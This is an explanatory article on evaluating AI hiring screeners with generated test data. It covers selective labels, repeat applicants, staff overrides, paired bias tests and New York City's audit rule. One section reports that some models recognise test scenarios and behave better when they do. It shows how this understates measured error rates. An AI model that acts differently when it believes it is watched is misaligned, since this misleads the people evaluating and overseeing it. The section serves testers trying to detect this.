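But the simplest case leaves out what each person asks the model to do. A tester who wants an unqualified applicant's résumé may ask for a weak one, whereas a real unqualified applicant asks for the strongest résumé the facts allow, perhaps with some exaggeration. Real résumés and the tester's may therefore become more alike in wording but less alike in the clues they give about whether the applicant is qualified. In Cui and colleagues' study, the workers whose earlier proposals had fitted the jobs least well gained most from AI, as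 one would expect if AI makes qualified and unqualified applicants harder to tell apart.

A tester can copy how applicants use language models by giving the model an applicant's real or sampled features and the job advertisement, and asking for a persuasive application. Since nobody knows exactly how many applicants do this, it makes sense to run the test with none, half and all of the résumés written this way. Human texts used for comparison also need a date, because résumés from 2020 show how people wrote without a model's help, and the firm's applicants may no longer write that way.

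### Outcomes that the firm never sees

Out of 1,000 applicants, the original screener interviews 80 qualified and 180 unqualified people and rejects 740, of whom 20 are qualified. If a manager records all 740 rejected applicants as unqualified, the records will show that the screener never misses a qualified applicant. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI recruitment systems, warns against this and recommends marking the outcomes of rejected applicants as missing.

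This problem is called *selective labels*, and an older version of it in medicine is called *verification bias*. Doctors give the definitive test mainly to patients who already look ill, so a diagnostic tool checked only on those patients may seem better or worse than it is. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) cites work by Corbin and colleagues showing that checking a model this way can substantially bias estimates of its performance on all the patients it is meant for.

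Statisticians can sometimes correct for the missing outcomes. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gives exact estimates under two assumptions. The first is that, among cases with the same recorded facts, those with known outcomes are no different from the rest. This can fail when a recruiter notices something in a phone call and never writes it down. The second is that every kind of case has some chance of acceptance. The résumé screener violates this by design, because it never interviews anyone without a finished project.

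The firm can estimate the share of qualified people among those it would reject by interviewing a random sample of them. In a sample of 200, it should expect to find about 5 qualified applicants, which would give an estimate of 2.5%, with a 95% interval of roughly 1% to 6%. The other 195 interviews would cost $487,500, although the firm would avoid losing the five qualified applicants, together worth $200,000. A work test for the same 200 people would probably cost much less.

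### Applicants who come back

The screener's decisions also affect the next year's applicants. Suppose the firm hires all 80 qualified people it interviews. That leaves 20 qualified and 900 unqualified people, and half of each group apply again the next year with the same résumé. Another 540 people apply for the first time, 10% of them qualified, which brings the total back to 1,000. Only 64 of the 1,000 are qualified, including 10 whom the screener has already rejected and will reject again. It also rejects a fifth of the 54 new qualified applicants, so it misses 32.5% of qualified applicants instead of 20%. The base rate and the mix of résumés within the qualified group have both changed, even though nobody has rewritten a résumé.

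The effect is larger when many employers use the same screener. If five employers each had an independent 20% chance of rejecting a qualified person, the chance that all five would reject that person would be 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%. If all five use the same screener and receive the same résumé, the chance is 20%. A test that scores one application at a time would not detect this systemic rejection. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) studies it using records of real applicants assessed by pymetrics, a company whose recommendations influence hiring at many employers.

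Unseen outcomes make these changes hard to follow. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) considers a decision-maker who wants to treat groups fairly over time but learns outcomes only for accepted people. The naive approach measures fairness among those people alone. A model can predict the missing outcomes, but the fairness measure then depends on how good the predictions are.

### Staff who overrule the system

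Many systems only recommend an action, and a person decides. Suppose recruiters reread the 740 rejected résumés. If they reinstate half of the 20 qualified applicants and 5% of the 720 unqualified ones, they save $400,000 in missed hires and spend $90,000 on wasted interviews. The risk falls from $1,250 to $940 per applicant. If they instead reinstate 10% of each group, they save $80,000 and spend $180,000, and the risk rises to $1,350. The screener is the same in both cases, so the firm can't predict the result by testing the screener alone.

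Many participants in the medical experiment by Bean and colleagues ignored correct suggestions from the chatbot. They were members of the public, and trained staff may use advice better. A firm can test how well its recruiters use the screener's recommendations by giving them the recommendations with résumés whose states are known, then scoring their final decisions.

### Changing one attribute and nothing else

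A *paired test* checks whether a screener treats people differently because of their name, age or background. Testers change that attribute and keep the rest of the text. *Beyond Outcome Gaps* (2026) starts with real, anonymised CVs and adds details such as a name, a hobby or an explained career gap, while leaving skills and experience alone. Any consistent difference in the screener's decisions between the two versions must come from the added detail, because nothing else differs. The tester should run each version several times, since a language model can give different answers to identical text.

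The result shows that the screener reacts to the attribute in the generated résumés. How often this would change decisions about real applicants depends on several things, including the cut-off. Suppose a name lowers an applicant's score by 1.5 points out of 10, and anyone who scores at least 7 gets an interview. The name changes the decision only for résumés that would otherwise score at least 7 but less than 8.5. If 30% of generated résumés but 10% of real ones fall in that range, the test will overstate the effect on interviews by a factor of three.

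How the screener compares applicants also matters. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) had 18 models choose between a neutral résumé and the same résumé with subtle social or cultural markers, and allowed ties. A fair model would favour neither version, so the win rate would be 50%. As the paper acknowledges, many employers instead assess applicants one by one from a larger pool. A slight preference can decide every choice between two otherwise equal résumés, but may hardly matter when applicants differ widely in experience.

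The size of the reaction also varies between models. In Amin's paired tests, GPT-4o scored applicants with names associated with Black or Hispanic people 1.4 to 1.8 points lower than others with the same credentials. DeepSeek's scores differed by at most 0.1 points between groups, and Grok slightly favoured Black applicants. There is little reason to trust the exact figures, because the paper contains contradictions elsewhere. A firm should still repeat a paired test when it changes models.

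An average can hide much of how a system reacts to a change in its input. Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring*, varied the attributes of profiles based on real freelancers. They found little discrimination against minority groups on average, but the model gave skills and experience different weight in different subgroups. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) gives examples of summaries that models wrote for pairs of résumés with different names. In one pair, GPT-4o mini credited one applicant with project management and system implementation, and the other with user consultation. The two sentences scored 0.97 and 0.06 on a scale of how much agency the wording conveys. These examples were chosen for their large gaps, so they don't show how common such gaps are. But a screener that read only the summaries would judge the two applicants on different evidence.

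A paired test also doesn't predict the gap in selection rates among real applicants, because groups may differ in experience, in the jobs they apply for and in how they write. Even a measured gap can mislead if it combines several jobs. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for each of two jobs. If a screener recommends 40 men and 10 women as doctors, and 10 men and 40 women as nurses, it recommends a quarter of each sex overall. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* uses a similar example to argue for analysing each position separately.

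### Cases that a model recognises as tests

A language model may behave differently if it recognises that a case is artificial. Since 2025, developers and outside testers have reported that leading models sometimes write in their reasoning that a scenario looks like a test, and that some models behave better when they do. A model that doesn't write this may still have treated the case as artificial.

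Suppose a triage tool recognises 40% of generated messages as tests, and makes mistakes on 2% of those and 10% of the rest. Its measured error rate is 0.4 × 2% + 0.6 × 10% = 6.8%. If it would make mistakes on 10% of all the messages if it treated them all as real, the test understates its error rate by about a third. The tester can't establish this just by comparing the two groups, because the recognised messages may also be easier.

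A better method here is a paired test, in which the tester runs the same messages twice, once with a note that they come from a test and once with a note that they come from live patients, and compares the tool's actions. A difference shows that the notes affect the tool's actions. If there is no difference, the tool may still react to clues in the messages about where they come from, or may not treat the notes as true.

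Testers also try to remove those clues. They can replace stock names and round numbers, copy the format of the firm's real records, and include the interruptions and irrelevant messages of ordinary work. The most realistic method is to run the new system on real incoming cases without acting on its decisions. The tester then has real text but doesn't know the true states, and can't see how people would respond to the system's replies. Mixing generated cases into that stream shows whether the system treats them differently from real ones.

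### New York City's rule on invented test data

Local Law 144 of 2021 bars employers in New York City from using an automated hiring tool unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) requires the auditor to calculate an *impact ratio* for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two, by dividing the group's selection rate by that of the most selected group. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, so whether the law applies can depend on how staff treat the tool's advice.

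The audit must normally use *historical data*, meaning data from the tool's actual use. The rule allows *test data*, which it defines as any other data, only if there isn't enough historical data for a statistically significant audit. An employer using a tool for the first time may rely on test data for this reason. The published summary must then explain why the auditor didn't use historical data and how they generated and obtained the test data.

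The rule doesn't require test data to resemble real applications. *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), an FAQ from the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, confirms that the department has set no requirements for test data, to leave room for good practice to develop. The department has no specific standard for statistical significance either.

The tester decides how qualified each simulated group is, and this choice affects the impact ratio. Suppose a firm's screener interviews 80% of qualified and 20% of unqualified people, whatever their group. If 20% of one group's real applicants and 10% of another's are qualified, the screener interviews 32% and 26% of them, so the impact ratio is 0.81. If the tester generates equally qualified groups, the ratio is 1. Both ratios are correct, but only 0.81 describes the outcome for the firm's real applicants.

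The law sets no limit on the gap in selection rates, although Amin writes that it mandates a gap of at most 4 percentage points. It compares rates by their ratio, not by the difference in points. Rates of 50% and 46% are 4 points apart, as are rates of 6% and 2%, but the impact ratio is 0.92 for the first pair and 0.33 for the second. One of the rule's worked examples includes a ratio of 0.33, and the department says in its answers that the law requires no specific action based on an audit's results. Other laws against discrimination still apply. Federal guidelines on employee selection treat a ratio below four-fifths as a warning sign, and Amin may have had that threshold in mind.

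Amin also inferred each applicant's sex and ethnicity from the name, but the department doesn't accept inferred data in an audit. A tester who invents the applicants can avoid the problem by recording the group assigned to each one.

In December 2025, the state comptroller concluded that enforcement of New York City's AI hiring law was "ineffective", partly because of inaccurate compliance reviews (DLA Piper, *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers*, 2026). The City Council is considering a broader bill that would require third-party validation before anyone could market, sell or deploy an AI system. In *Committee of the Whole Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Legislative Proposals* (2026), Tomkowitz opposes that requirement on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, and prefers risk assessments and documentation, limited to high-risk uses.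 Tomkowitz also objects that several of the council's AI proposals would require compliance with standards that don't yet exist.

### What a report of a test should contain

The law requires disclosure only of how the auditor produced the test data, but a reader who has to act on the result needs to know more. This table shows how a firm might report a hypothetical test of the résumé screener.

| Item | Example |
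|---|---|
| Claim | The screener costs less per applicant than interviewing everybody |
| States | Qualified means passing a four-hour work test; the hiring manager set the pass mark |
| Base rates | 10% qualified, from a random sample of 200 applicants (standard error 2 points); 500 résumés drawn in each state, then reweighted |
| Prompts | 20 prompts by five people, printed in full; features from a published table; no prompt named the state |
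| Generator | Model name and version, sampling settings, seed and dates; not the model inside the screener |
| Checks | Two recruiters read 100 résumés without the labels; three contradicted their labels |
| Human comparison | On 100 real résumés from each state, the screener interviewed 80% of qualified and 20% of unqualified people, against 90% and 10% on generated résumés |
| Result | $625 per applicant on generated résumés; $1,250 after correction, with a standard error of $184 |
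| Not supported | Savings in later years, fairness between groups, other jobs, later versions of the screener |

The report should also state how many of the cases are independent. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026), presented as an audit of whether models are ready for use in hiring, reports results from 16,800 evaluations. Four models each judged 210 résumés 20 times, and those résumés are variants of 14 originals written by GPT-5.6. The repeated calls show how much a model's answers vary on the same résumé, but they add no new applicants.

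The practitioner's guide *Are there scenarios where synthetic data may not be reliable?* (hamel.dev, 2025) warns that synthetic data may be unreliable for specialised documents such as medical records, for languages and dialects with little training data, and for groups that models may misrepresent. It also advises using real data when nobody can check whether the samples are realistic.

The conclusions that a test doesn't support are the easiest part of a report to omit, and few readers will work them out for themselves. *When Hiring Becomes Agent-Mediated* (2026), which tested screening procedures on constructed résumés, is a good example of how to report them. It states that the work involved no real applicants and doesn't establish that any application is qualified. It also says the résumés are unsuitable for claims about fairness, because the researchers didn't control university prestige,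 location or employment gaps.
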